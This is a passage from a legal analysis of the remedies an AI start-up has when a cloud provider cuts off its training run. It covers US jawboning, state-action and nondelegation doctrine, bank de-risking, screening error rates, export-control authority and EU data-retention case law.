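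An official who wants the provider to cut off the start-up may be able to use informal pressure, often called "jawboning", instead of an order. The main limits on such pressure come from cases about speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) recounts that the commission reminded distributors it could recommend prosecutions, and that police officers followed up to see what they had done. The Supreme Court called this a "system of informal censorship" and held that it violated the First Amendment. The publishers brought the case, although the commission had pressured the distributors. The start-up would be in a similar position to the publishers.

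*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the principle to financial services. Maria Vullo regulated insurers and banks in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that she had told an insurer it could avoid liability for unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. She had also sent letters advising banks and insurers to consider whether dealing with the NRA could harm their reputations. The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The Free Speech Center's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* explains that the Court relied on the rule from *Bantam Books* that officials may not use a third party to do what the Constitution forbids them to do themselves.

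Justice Sotomayor's reasoning fits cloud providers well. According to a passage in The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech*, an intermediary is often "less invested in the speaker's message" than the speaker, and so is less likely to risk angering its regulator. A provider with 500 large customers will not normally risk its supply of chips for one of them.

To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts consider an official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. No single factor decides the case. If a BIS official told a provider that its next licence application would go more smoothly without the start-up as a customer, a court would probably find coercion, since BIS could cut off the provider's supply of chips. Merely passing on public information about the start-up's owners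 would probably count as persuasion.

However, these decisions only protect people from pressure aimed at their speech. The start-up could rely on them if officials acted because they disliked its chatbot's political answers or its founder's criticism of the government. If officials acted because they suspected the start-up had a hidden Chinese parent company, it would have to rely on due process or argue that training a model is expression, which courts have not settled.

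Payday lenders made the due process argument against bank regulators over Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department campaign begun in 2013 that targeted banks serving businesses with a high risk of fraud. The lenders said regulators had privately pressed banks to close the lenders' accounts and had damaged the lenders' reputations without a hearing. A federal judge let the claim proceed but refused an injunction in 2017 because the lenders' evidence did not show that regulators had caused the closures. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the regulators, settled in 2019 and acknowledged that some employees had acted inconsistently with its policies.

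*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes causation a serious obstacle in speech cases too. Two states and several social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts, and the plaintiffs had not sufficiently linked their injuries to the officials or shown that the injuries were likely to recur. A cloud provider nearly always has its own reason to drop a risky customer, and the start-up may never learn that an official called the provider.

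A customer who can show the connection may still win little in court. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the Second Circuit ended the NRA's suit in 2025 because it considered the law at the time of Vullo's actions too unclear to hold her personally liable. Courts have also made it very hard to win damages from federal officials for constitutional violations. Public threats are easier to prove. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) reports a ruling that Attorney General Pam Bondi violated the First Amendment by demanding that platforms censor speech, a demand she had boasted about on Fox News. In June 2026 Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz introduced the JAWBONE Act to improve protection against such pressure. Masnick and Gellis cover the bill favourably in *jawboning*. The bill's full title indicates that it concerns "networked expression", so a start-up cut off over its ownership might gain nothing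 from it.

The provider's contract can make informal pressure more effective. Amazon's standard cloud agreement has long let the company terminate it immediately to comply with the law "or requests of governmental entities". Under such a clause, a provider could give in to an official's request without breaching the contract.

### When the provider acts alone

In *Vullo*, the Court examined what the official had done. If the start-up can't identify an official who intervened, it must show that the provider's own decision counts as the government's. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argues that courts should keep these questions separate and that *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the leading case on private decisions, is a poor fit for claims of official coercion. But *Blum* does fit the start-up's case if the provider acted out of fear without an official intervening.

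The plaintiffs in *Blum* were patients in private New York nursing homes, and the government paid for their care. Regulations required each home to have doctors review whether patients still needed its level of care. When the doctors decided some patients did not, the homes planned to move them and officials prepared to adjust their benefits. The patients wanted notice and a hearing. They pointed out that homes could face penalties for keeping people who no longer needed to be there.

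The Supreme Court ruled against the patients seven to two. It held that a state is responsible for a private decision only if it compelled the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the state's. Approving or acquiescing in the choice is not enough. The regulations did not dictate what should happen to any particular patient, and the doctors had used professional judgment, so the state was not responsible despite the penalties. A cloud provider that refuses a customer for fear of a penalty is in much the same position, as long as the rule lets the provider judge which customers are suspicious.

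In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held five to four that the First Amendment did not bind a private non-profit organisation that New York City had chosen to run its public-access television channels. State rules required the organisation to accept programmes on a first-come, first-served basis, but it suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. The Court reasoned that governments have not traditionally been the only ones to run such channels, and that heavy regulation does not make a company part of the state. Renting out computers is even further from a traditional government function.

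The start-up's best reply would be that a detailed rule leaves the provider nothing to judge. If BIS required providers to cut off every customer whose parent company was on an official list, a provider matching names would be carrying out the government's decision, and a customer could compare it to the railways in *Skinner*. A duty to cut off "high-risk" customers would leave more to the provider's judgment and so look more like *Blum*, which means that a vaguer rule may protect the customer less, as with monitoring.

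The customer's main remedy is then contract law, which favours the provider. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon suspended Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, with little more than a day's notice. Amazon said that Parler had failed to remove violent posts. Parler claimed that the contract entitled it to 30 days to fix the problem, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service, finding that the contract probably allowed an immediate suspension. Parler was offline for about five weeks. A customer as large as the start-up might negotiate better terms, though it has few other providers it could threaten to switch to.

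The provider's incentives also favour dropping the start-up. If it makes a 20 per cent profit on the start-up's rental, keeping the customer is worth about $4.6 million. If serving a violator could get the provider barred from buying controlled chips, at a cost of $5 billion, the provider would be better off dropping the start-up once the chance of a ban exceeded about one in 1,000.

### Account closures at banks

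Banks have responded to such incentives by "de-risking", their term for closing accounts or refusing a whole class of customers instead of examining each one. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that 80 per cent of banks along the US border with Mexico had limited or refused accounts for customers considered high-risk, because those customers attracted closer scrutiny from regulators. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 75 per cent of large international banks reported a decline in the accounts they held for foreign banks. Two-thirds of American charities working abroad told researchers in 2017 that they had trouble with their banks. The trouble was mostly delays, fees and demands for more documents, but about 10 per cent had been unable to open an account and 6 per cent had lost one.

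Banks can reasonably defend these decisions by pointing out that a small money-transfer company may bring in less than it costs to monitor. The Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor. Banks also point out that regulators fined them for serving the wrong customers and criticised them over "reputation risk", the risk of bad publicity. Many give no reason for closing an account because they are not allowed to tell customers about suspicion reports.

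Critics reply that de-risking harms people who have done nothing wrong and can't correct a mistake they never hear about. It can also defeat its purpose if money moves to channels that nobody monitors. Some critics also say banks closed accounts because they disliked customers' beliefs or lawful businesses. The evidence for this is mixed. Reuters reviewed more than 8,000 complaints to the federal consumer bureau about closed accounts and found only 35 that mentioned politics, religion, conservatives or Christians. But many customers don't complain, and those who received no explanation could not know the reason.

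President Trump acted on the political criticism in an executive order of 7 August 2025. The order declared that banks should base decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses", and told regulators to stop using reputation risk and to look for banks that had restricted customers over their beliefs or lawful business. In October, two regulators proposed a rule to stop their examiners from penalising banks over reputation risk. In December, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published preliminary findings that between 2020 and 2023 the nine largest had all restricted or given extra scrutiny to lawful industries, including oil and gas, firearms, tobacco and digital assets.

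In January 2026, Trump sued JPMorgan Chase for $5 billion because it had closed his accounts after the Capitol attack. The bank denied closing them for political reasons. Even the President had to rely largely on commercial law, including the duty to perform a contract in good faith.

The executive order limits the reasons a bank may use to drop a customer, and a similar rule for cloud providers could stop them from refusing, for example, every start-up with a Chinese investor. The order does not give customers a right to see the evidence against them or to appeal. A bank that reviews a customer individually and wrongly suspects them can still close the account.

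### How many flags would be wrong

Individual reviews matter because even a good screening system would flag mostly innocent companies. Suppose that a provider has 500 large customers and that 5 of them are breaking an export rule. Its screening catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else:

- Violators flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- Innocent customers flagged: 495 × 0.05 = 24.75
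- Total flags: 29.25

About 25 of the 29 flagged customers, or 85 per cent, have done nothing wrong. A flagged customer could cite that figure against the system, and the provider could reply, also accurately, that the system clears 95 per cent of innocent customers. The parties in *Mathews* had a similar disagreement. Officials had reversed 58.6 per cent of one group of appealed decisions, but by another calculation the overall reversal rate was only 3.3 per cent. Powell gave such figures limited weight, partly because claimants could keep adding new evidence.

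A second review, by a person who hears from the customers, would help a great deal. If the reviewer cleared 90 per cent of the innocent companies and wrongly cleared 10 per cent of the violators, about 4 violators and 2 or 3 innocent companies would remain. Reviewing all 29 companies at $4,500 each, the highest cost in the bank survey of customer reviews, would cost about $130,000, compared with about $384,000 for one day's use of the start-up's 8,000 chips.

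### A procedure for an interrupted run

With these figures, one can apply the *Mathews* factors to the start-up. Courts would require the resulting procedure only if the government was responsible for the cut-off, but a legislature could require it of providers by statute.

The start-up has a lot at stake, and its losses would be hard to repair. By day 20 it has spent about $7.7 million on computing, and a competitor may release a similar model while the start-up waits. Eldridge could recover his missing payments, but a refund for unused chip-hours would not make up for the start-up's lost time. Still, the start-up is a company with investors, and a court would hardly treat its loss like a family's loss of welfare. The risk of error is high, and a short review reduces it with little effort. The government has a strong interest in stopping a dangerous or illegal run, but that interest mostly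 concerns what happens to the chips and the model during the review, and it can be protected without hiding the accusation from the start-up.

So the provider should notify the start-up no later than the moment it cuts off access, and should name the rule and the facts that triggered the decision. If the provider thinks a company in Shenzhen owns the start-up, it should name the company and the records it relied on. If a classifier flagged the start-up, the provider should say what kind of activity looked suspicious. A bare statement that the start-up violated the terms of service gives the start-up nothing to answer. Following *Ralls*, officials could withhold classified evidence but would have to disclose the rest.

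The appeal should be fast. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a racehorse trainer whom New York suspended for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him before a hearing, but held that the hearing had to be prompt, because otherwise he could serve the full suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. A 60-day training run raises the same problem. One workable timetable would give the start-up a written answer within a day, a decision within three days from someone at the provider who had not made the original one, and a ruling within ten days from an official independent of the investigation. A trial-style hearing would take too long to be much use.

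Whether the run continues in the meantime should depend on what is suspected. If the doubt is about ownership papers, the run could continue under closer monitoring. Ten more days would add a sixth of the planned computing, about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations at 40 per cent utilisation. A provider that knew of an export violation could not lawfully allow this without temporary permission from BIS. BIS gave such permission in 2019, when it let American companies continue some dealings with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei under a temporary licence that it extended several times. The November 2026 rule similarly gives data centres 90 days to obtain licences for existing customers.

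If the run itself might be dangerous, the provider should pause it and keep the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model from which training can resume. The provider would store it encrypted, with the start-up holding the key, and neither release nor delete it until the appeal ended. Ordinary contracts don't guarantee this. Amazon's standard agreement gives most departing customers 30 days to retrieve their data, but not those it terminates for cause. Without a checkpoint, a wrongly accused start-up could lose all $7.7 million of computing rather than days of work. Storage would matter even more under an automatic shutdown like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, since a customer could object only after the machines had stopped.

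Someone would also have to pay for 8,000 chips left idle or reserved during a pause. If the government ordered the pause, it could pay, as it pays providers for help with wiretaps, and the expense would give officials a reason to decide quickly. A provider that acted on its own could credit the customer if the customer won its appeal.

### Would notice help violators?

The main objection to advance notice is that it would help the four or five of the 29 flagged customers who really are violators. With a few days' warning, they could copy the model to another provider, destroy records or set up a new front company.

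This is a good argument against warning a customer before acting, and due process does not always require such a warning. The argument is much weaker once the provider has stopped the chips, because the violator then knows something has happened. Explaining why gives the violator little more chance to escape, particularly if the provider has also blocked downloads of the checkpoint. Secrecy helps investigators more while they are watching a customer who still has service. In such a case they could ask a judge to postpone notice, as they can when they seek bank records, but they would need to show a specific danger, such as the destruction of evidence.

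The reasons are harder to disclose safely. A violator who learned which readings exposed it could disguise its next run, and the people who evaded Rahman and Tajdari's classifier most successfully had known how an earlier version worked. The provider could give thresholds and technical details only to the independent reviewer and tell the customer the factual accusation. Some violators would still learn from the accusation. But withholding it from all 29 customers to avoid helping four or five would also deprive the reviewer of the best source of information about the other 25.

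### Customers outside the United States

Foreign ownership does not by itself remove these protections, as Ralls's victory shows. A Chinese-owned start-up incorporated in Delaware and renting machines in Virginia could make the same due process claim. The claim is much weaker for a foreign company with no American presence. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that an Iranian opposition group with an office and a bank account in the United States had due process rights. The next year it denied them to an Irish group that had not shown substantial connections with the country. A Singaporean company renting machines in Virginia would fall between these cases, and one renting them in Malaysia would probably have no claim. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, which rules out most jawboning claims by such organisations.

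Some foreign companies have won under statutes. When the Defense Department labelled the phone maker Xiaomi a Chinese military company in January 2021, a federal judge blocked the decision within two months because the department's evidence was weak. The department had relied partly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on an award to its founder. Xiaomi could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but export controls are exempt from that law. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, therefore had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers. The D.C. Circuit rejected its request for an injunction in 2022. A company on the Entity List can also ask in writing to be removed, but it stays on the list while officials consider the request.

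If an American provider drops a foreign customer on its own initiative, the customer can bring a contract claim, usually in the court or arbitration forum named in the provider's terms. Customers in the EU may also have statutory complaint rights. Local courts can sometimes act faster than American ones. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days, before the court ruled. Nayara was a large company in a country where Microsoft does a lot of business, and a small start-up in Malaysia would have far less leverage. A Malaysian judge also could not order BIS to issue a licence.

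## How much regulatory power can be handed to a private company

A start-up with no right to a hearing might still regain access to the chips by showing that the rule behind the refusal was invalid. The provider can make the same argument, often more easily, because the rule binds it directly. Either could argue that Congress never gave the agency power to impose the duty, or that the agency left a company to make a decision that belongs to officials.

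### Emergency powers and foreign customers

The 2024 proposal rested mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" largely from abroad. The President may then investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and may demand records and reports about those transactions.

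A foreign start-up's rental fits this description fairly well, since the Treasury's sanctions rules have long counted contracts and services as property. But the President can use these powers only against the declared threat, which was foreign hacking. This limit probably explains why the reporting duty covered only foreign customers and only models that could help with cyberattacks. For American companies, Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industry. The order required developers and owners of large clusters to report on themselves.

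The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the proposal exceeded IEEPA's limits by reaching dealings among Americans. A Texas web host would have to collect details from a Texas bakery, although no foreigner had any interest in the deal. The Coalition cited *Dames & Moore*, the 1981 case about Iranian assets. The Supreme Court held there that IEEPA did not authorise the President to suspend Americans' claims against Iran, because the claims were not themselves transactions in Iranian property. (The Court upheld the suspension on other grounds.)

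The government could answer that a provider can't find its foreign customers without asking everyone. That is a persuasive reason to ask about nationality, but a weaker one for keeping a domestic customer's payment details on file. The government could also avoid the problem by drafting the rule as a prohibition. Sanctions rules under IEEPA generally forbid dealings with listed people but don't order banks to screen every customer. Banks screen customers anyway because they can be punished for dealing with a listed person by mistake.

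IEEPA also forbids the President to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the movement of information or informational materials across borders. The Act's examples include publications, films, artworks and news feeds. The Coalition objected that the proposal covered proxy services and the system that translates website names into internet addresses, both of which mainly carry information. In December 2020 a federal judge blocked restrictions on TikTok, including a ban on hosting it in the United States, partly because they would have indirectly regulated the material its users exchanged. A start-up that rents chips has a weaker case because it is buying computation, though it could still argue that the finished model is information.

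### What the tariff ruling changes

The Commerce Department could still finalise the identity checks, but a court reviewing their basis in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would now consider *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which six Supreme Court justices held that the Act does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had relied on two words in the Act, "regulate" and "importation", to tax imports from nearly every trading partner. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that when Congress grants the power to tax, it does so expressly, and that none of the powers listed in IEEPA is a power to raise revenue.

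An identity check raises no revenue, so the holding doesn't forbid it. Roberts also described the listed powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and a cloud provider with foreign customers is one of those domestic actors. The Court declined to say what else the power to regulate imports includes. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding "narrow, but significant".

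Another part of Roberts's opinion could cause more trouble for a cloud rule, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined it. It applied the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to show clear authorisation from Congress before using a power of great economic and political importance. No President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in its half-century, and Roberts counted this against them. Cloud providers could similarly argue that compulsory identity checks for internet customers are a new use of IEEPA.

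They would probably struggle to find five votes for that argument. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary in the tariff case, and the three dissenters argued for a foreign affairs exception. The sums are also much smaller. The Coalition's bank-based costs come to at least $500 million for a provider with a million customers, while the plan the Court rejected on similar reasoning in 2023 would have cancelled $430 billion in student loans.

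*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that, under the doctrine and other administrative law, Congress would have to pass new legislation before agencies could make AI developers seek approval for their models. This is plausible for a licensing system covering the whole American industry, but less convincing for a rule that makes providers ask foreign customers for identification.

### Binding numbers without public comment

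The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally requires an agency to publish a proposed binding rule, invite comments and explain its final choice. Courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious". In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule and invited comments, but it left out the most important number and let the Secretary of Commerce decide later which technical conditions made a model reportable. BIS called that future decision a "binding interpretation".

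The Coalition objected that an agency can interpret a rule without public comment only if the interpretation follows from the rule's text. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), one of the cases it cited, the department's published rule required sturdy enclosures for dangerous animals. An internal memo added that the outer fence had to be eight feet high, and inspectors cited a dealer in lions and tigers whose fence was six feet. The Seventh Circuit held that the department could not derive "eight feet" from "sturdy" and should have sought comments first. Likewise, nothing in the phrase "could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity" implies a threshold of 10²⁶ operations rather than 10²⁵.

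The government might invoke the APA's exemption for foreign affairs. In March 2025 the State Department declared that cross-border trade was a foreign affairs function. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected judges to decide for themselves whether that was right.

The 2026 rule largely avoids this dispute because it was issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is exempt from most of the APA. The exemption, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), covers notice and comment, formal hearings, and judicial review. A provider therefore generally can't use the APA to challenge the 12,000,000 TPP threshold as arbitrary or to object that BIS ignored its comments.

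Civil penalties are an exception, since BIS must offer a formal hearing before imposing one. A provider accused of serving a forbidden customer can therefore defend itself at a hearing, but a customer that the provider turns away out of caution doesn't get one.

The 2018 Act also covers a narrower range of activities, mainly the export, re-export and transfer within a foreign country of goods, software and technology, along with some activities of Americans connected with weapons and foreign military intelligence. It does not mention renting out computing time. To reach a Malaysian data centre that takes on a Chinese customer, BIS has to treat the rental as a transfer of the chips, even though they stay in the same racks.

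The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its new control a "logical extension of existing controls". It has a reasonable argument, because the Act defines a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user. A data centre could reply that it still operates the chips itself and that BIS told companies in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing fell outside the regulations. It could raise these arguments against a penalty, even though it can't bring an ordinary APA challenge to the rule.

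The pending Remote Access Security Act would largely settle the dispute over BIS's authority. Because the bill would amend the 2018 Act, new rules on cloud access would presumably have the same exemption from public comment and review, which could give customers and providers less say over how BIS uses that authority.

### From coal prices to racehorses

Even an agency with clear authority may not hand government power to a private party without supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* traces this principle, called private nondelegation, to *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936). Congress had let large coal producers and miners' representatives agree on wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court struck the arrangement down, partly because the private parties setting the terms could have interests opposed to their competitors'.

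Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission and the commission set the prices.

Securities regulation works similarly. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, writes rules for stockbrokers and disciplines those who break them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can change FINRA's rules and review its penalties, and courts have generally accepted the arrangement. But in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine, a brokerage, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have forced the firm out of the securities business at once, so a victory at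 the SEC might have come too late to save it. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

That same month the Court was more willing to let a private company help with calculations. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecom companies to subsidise phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company estimates how much the subsidies will cost each quarter, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the charge. The Supreme Court upheld this system six to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. FCC rules also forbid the company to make policy or interpret unclear provisions, which it must refer to the FCC.

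The hardest recent cases concern the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that Congress put in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety in 2020, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit struck down the law in 2022 because the FTC could not reject the Authority's policy choices, even on questions such as which horseshoes to allow. Congress then gave the FTC power to change any of the Authority's rules, and the Fifth and Sixth Circuits now agree that this solved the problem with rulemaking.

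Courts still disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, decided on 11 June 2026, Judge Duncan of the Fifth Circuit held that the Authority had too much independent power to investigate, search, fine and sue. The FTC could review a penalty afterwards, but the penalty normally took effect at once, and an owner who settled might never get a decision from the FTC. One veterinarian received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban after the Authority's investigators searched his trailer, where he had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. Duncan compared the system to letting car enthusiasts with radar guns stop and ticket drivers while the police and the mayor reviewed the fines later.

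The Sixth Circuit had upheld the law in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025), Chief Judge Sutton reasoned that the Authority was subordinate because it lacked the final say over both rules and enforcement. His court had noted in an earlier ruling that the FTC could use its rulemaking power to make the Authority seek approval before enforcing anything. This is a fair reply to Duncan, but the power does little for a horse owner if the FTC has never used it in this way.

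The Supreme Court had ordered both courts to reconsider their earlier decisions in light of *Consumers' Research*, and each reached the same result as before. *Off to the Races* (2026), a summary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, predicts that the dispute will return to the Supreme Court. In September 2026, Supreme Court Report listed a pending petition from a Texas racing company on whether the Authority's leaders must be appointed like federal officers.

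For now, a private body may assist the government if a public agency keeps real control. The horse racing cases have not settled whether an agency keeps enough control if it reviews decisions only after they take effect.

### Which jobs need an official's judgment

Collecting an identity document from the start-up's founder is clerical work, but deciding whether the document is good enough takes some judgment under a standard like the 2024 proposal's "reasonable belief". So the same start-up could pass at one provider and fail at another. BIS could remove most of this discretion by listing acceptable documents and specifying what a provider must do when two of them conflict.

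Counting chip-hours most resembles the work of the FCC's private company, since an official with the same billing records can repeat the calculation. Converting chip-hours into operations requires more care, because the result depends on utilisation. For a run near the threshold, a provider that chose the utilisation figure would also be choosing whether to report the customer. If the agency prescribed the figure or a way to measure it, the provider would again be doing only arithmetic.

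Deciding whether a model "could be used" for harm is a policy judgment. Almost any capable language model could help a hacker write a convincing email, so someone has to decide how much danger justifies a report. Under the 2024 proposal, the Secretary would have decided this by setting technical conditions for providers to apply. That would have reduced the delegation problem, although the Coalition attacked it as a way around public comment. An agency could address both objections by publishing its conditions after taking comments.

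The main difficulty with that solution is speed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* warns that administrative procedure may be too slow for regulating AI. An agency could partly make up for this by following the FCC's practice and requiring providers to refer unclear cases to officials. That would work best with a high threshold, since an agency could answer questions about 20 training runs a year much more easily than about 20,000.

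The rule determines how much discretion a provider has in ending service. A provider told to disconnect every company on an official list only has to identify those companies correctly, but if the rule covers "high-risk" customers, the provider decides who loses service. If an official reviews that decision only weeks later, a start-up that lost service may already have failed, which puts it in a position somewhat like Alpine's. But FINRA could shut Alpine out of the whole securities industry, while a start-up refused by one provider can try another. That difference would mostly disappear if providers shared a blacklist.

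### Obeying a rule or exercising power

The main counterargument is that a company complying with a rule exercises no government power. Everyone subject to a law has to work out what it requires. A bartender who must not serve drunk customers has to judge who is drunk, and an employer has to examine a new worker's papers, but neither becomes a regulator by doing so. A cloud provider likewise decides what to do with its own machines to avoid its own liability. It can't fine the start-up under the law, subpoena its records or set rules for its competitors.

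For an ordinary cloud rule, this argument is probably right. The private parties in the coal and horse racing cases could legally bind others, whereas a provider that refuses a customer is mostly using its own freedom to choose whom it serves. Banks have had to make much vaguer judgments about suspicious customers for decades, and courts do not appear to have treated that duty as an unlawful delegation. Even a provider that must judge whether a model is dangerous may only be complying with a badly written rule.

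The argument is weaker if a rule gives the provider powers that an ordinary company lacks. For example, a law might bar a customer from every other cloud based on one provider's finding, or let an industry clearing house decide who was safe to serve. Such a body would resemble the horse racing Authority and would need close supervision. If Google or Microsoft helped decide whether a rival AI developer could rent chips, it would also raise the concern in *Carter Coal* about companies regulating their competitors. Challengers to the horse racing law failed on a similar claim because they had not shown that the Authority's directors had a financial interest in regulating competitors. An AI start-up could probably show such an interest much more easily.

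The Fifth Circuit's decision might also allow a start-up to bring a nondelegation claim without first proving that its cloud provider was part of the state. The court held that the Authority was a private body, so its directors did not have to be appointed as federal officers, but it still found that the Authority had received too much government power.

The more judgment a private company exercises, the harder it is to attribute its decision to the government under *Blum*, the nursing home case, but the stronger a nondelegation claim becomes. In principle, a start-up refused under a vague rule could therefore lose the state-action claim and win the nondelegation claim. But it loses both if the court sees the refusal as mere compliance, and a vague duty to refuse "high-risk" customers makes that result more likely.

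## Limits under European and British law

An American customer usually has to show that a provider's search or refusal counts as government action before constitutional limits apply. In the EU, the customer can instead challenge the law that made the provider act. A law that makes a company collect or hand over data about people is itself a state interference with their rights, so a court can go straight to whether the state has justified it.

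### The law as the interference

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's own institutions, and national governments when they carry out EU law. Article 7 protects private life, the home and communications. Article 8 protects personal data, and Article 47 gives people an effective remedy before a court. Legislators may limit privacy and data protection if the limit leaves the core of the right intact and is proportionate. A proportionate measure has to be:

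- suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve a genuine public aim
- necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work as well
- balanced, meaning that the harm to the right does not outweigh the benefit

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, is especially strict about privacy and allows only interference that is "strictly necessary". The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar test under the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that also binds Britain.

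Indirect pressure can also count as interference. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), Poland challenged an EU directive that made large content-sharing platforms liable for users' copyright violations unless they made "best efforts" to block them. The Court of Justice held that platforms could in practice comply only by filtering uploads automatically, and that the legislature was responsible for the resulting limit on free expression. It upheld the directive because of its safeguards, including a complaints procedure with human review. Platforms also did not have to block material if they would have to assess its content independently to recognise it as illegal. An American court applying *Blum*, the nursing home case, might well have treated the platforms' decisions as private.

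The Charter does not directly govern a choice a provider makes entirely for its own reasons, but ordinary EU privacy legislation binds companies as well as governments. American companies may scan their customers' messages for images of child abuse without special permission. European law protects the confidentiality of messages, so legislators had to grant an exception to allow scanning. In July 2026 the EU approved a regulation letting online services resume voluntary scanning, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026). The extension is temporary, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

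### What made blanket retention unlawful

A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to record who contacted whom, when and from where, and to keep the records for between six months and two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice declared the directive invalid. It held that requiring companies to keep the records and giving authorities access to them were separate interferences with privacy. The Court accepted that the records helped to fight serious crime and that the directive did not cover the content of messages. But it found that the directive applied to practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime. The directive also set no clear limits on access, did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand, and did too little to keep the data secure.

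The next day Tele2, a Swedish telephone company, told its regulator that it would stop keeping the records. Sweden insisted that its national law still applied, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice together with a British case. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court ruled that governments could not require "general and indiscriminate" retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. They could require targeted retention to fight serious crime, as long as they limited the types of data, the people covered and the retention period to what was strictly necessary. Objective evidence had to link the people or places covered to serious crime. A court or independent body had to approve access in advance, except in urgent cases. The authorities also had to notify the people affected once doing so would no longer harm the investigation.

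*La Quadrature du Net* (2020), named after a French digital rights group, kept the ban but set out what governments could still require:

| Data | Whose data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Everyone's, for a limited period | A genuine, serious threat to national security |
| Traffic and location data | That of particular groups or places | Serious crime and serious threats to public security |
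| Internet addresses from which people connect | Everyone's, for a limited period | Serious crime and serious threats to public security |
| Names and other identity details | Everyone's | Crime in general |

The same judgment dealt with a French law that required companies to run software on their networks to detect signs of terrorism. Requiring a cloud provider to run a training classifier on all its customers would be similar. The Court allowed such analysis only in response to a serious threat to national security, for a limited time and under review by a court or independent body. The software's criteria had to be specific and reliable. Because some errors were inevitable, a person had to re-examine each match before the authorities acted against anyone, which would be especially important for a classifier whose flags are wrong three-quarters of the time.

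In a second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, in 2024, the Court relaxed the rule on internet addresses. France was using them to identify people who shared copyrighted files. The Court allowed general retention of addresses to fight ordinary offences, provided companies stored them strictly apart from other data, so that nobody could combine the two to reconstruct a person's private life.

Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court, proposed in September 2026 to extend this reasoning to all traffic and location data. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would allow blanket retention if technical barriers kept the categories of data separate throughout and retention stayed within what was strictly necessary. He still found that a Belgian law fell short, because it lacked such barriers and in some circumstances let companies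 choose which data to keep and extend the retention period themselves. He considered a law that gave companies that much discretion too unclear to be proportionate. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

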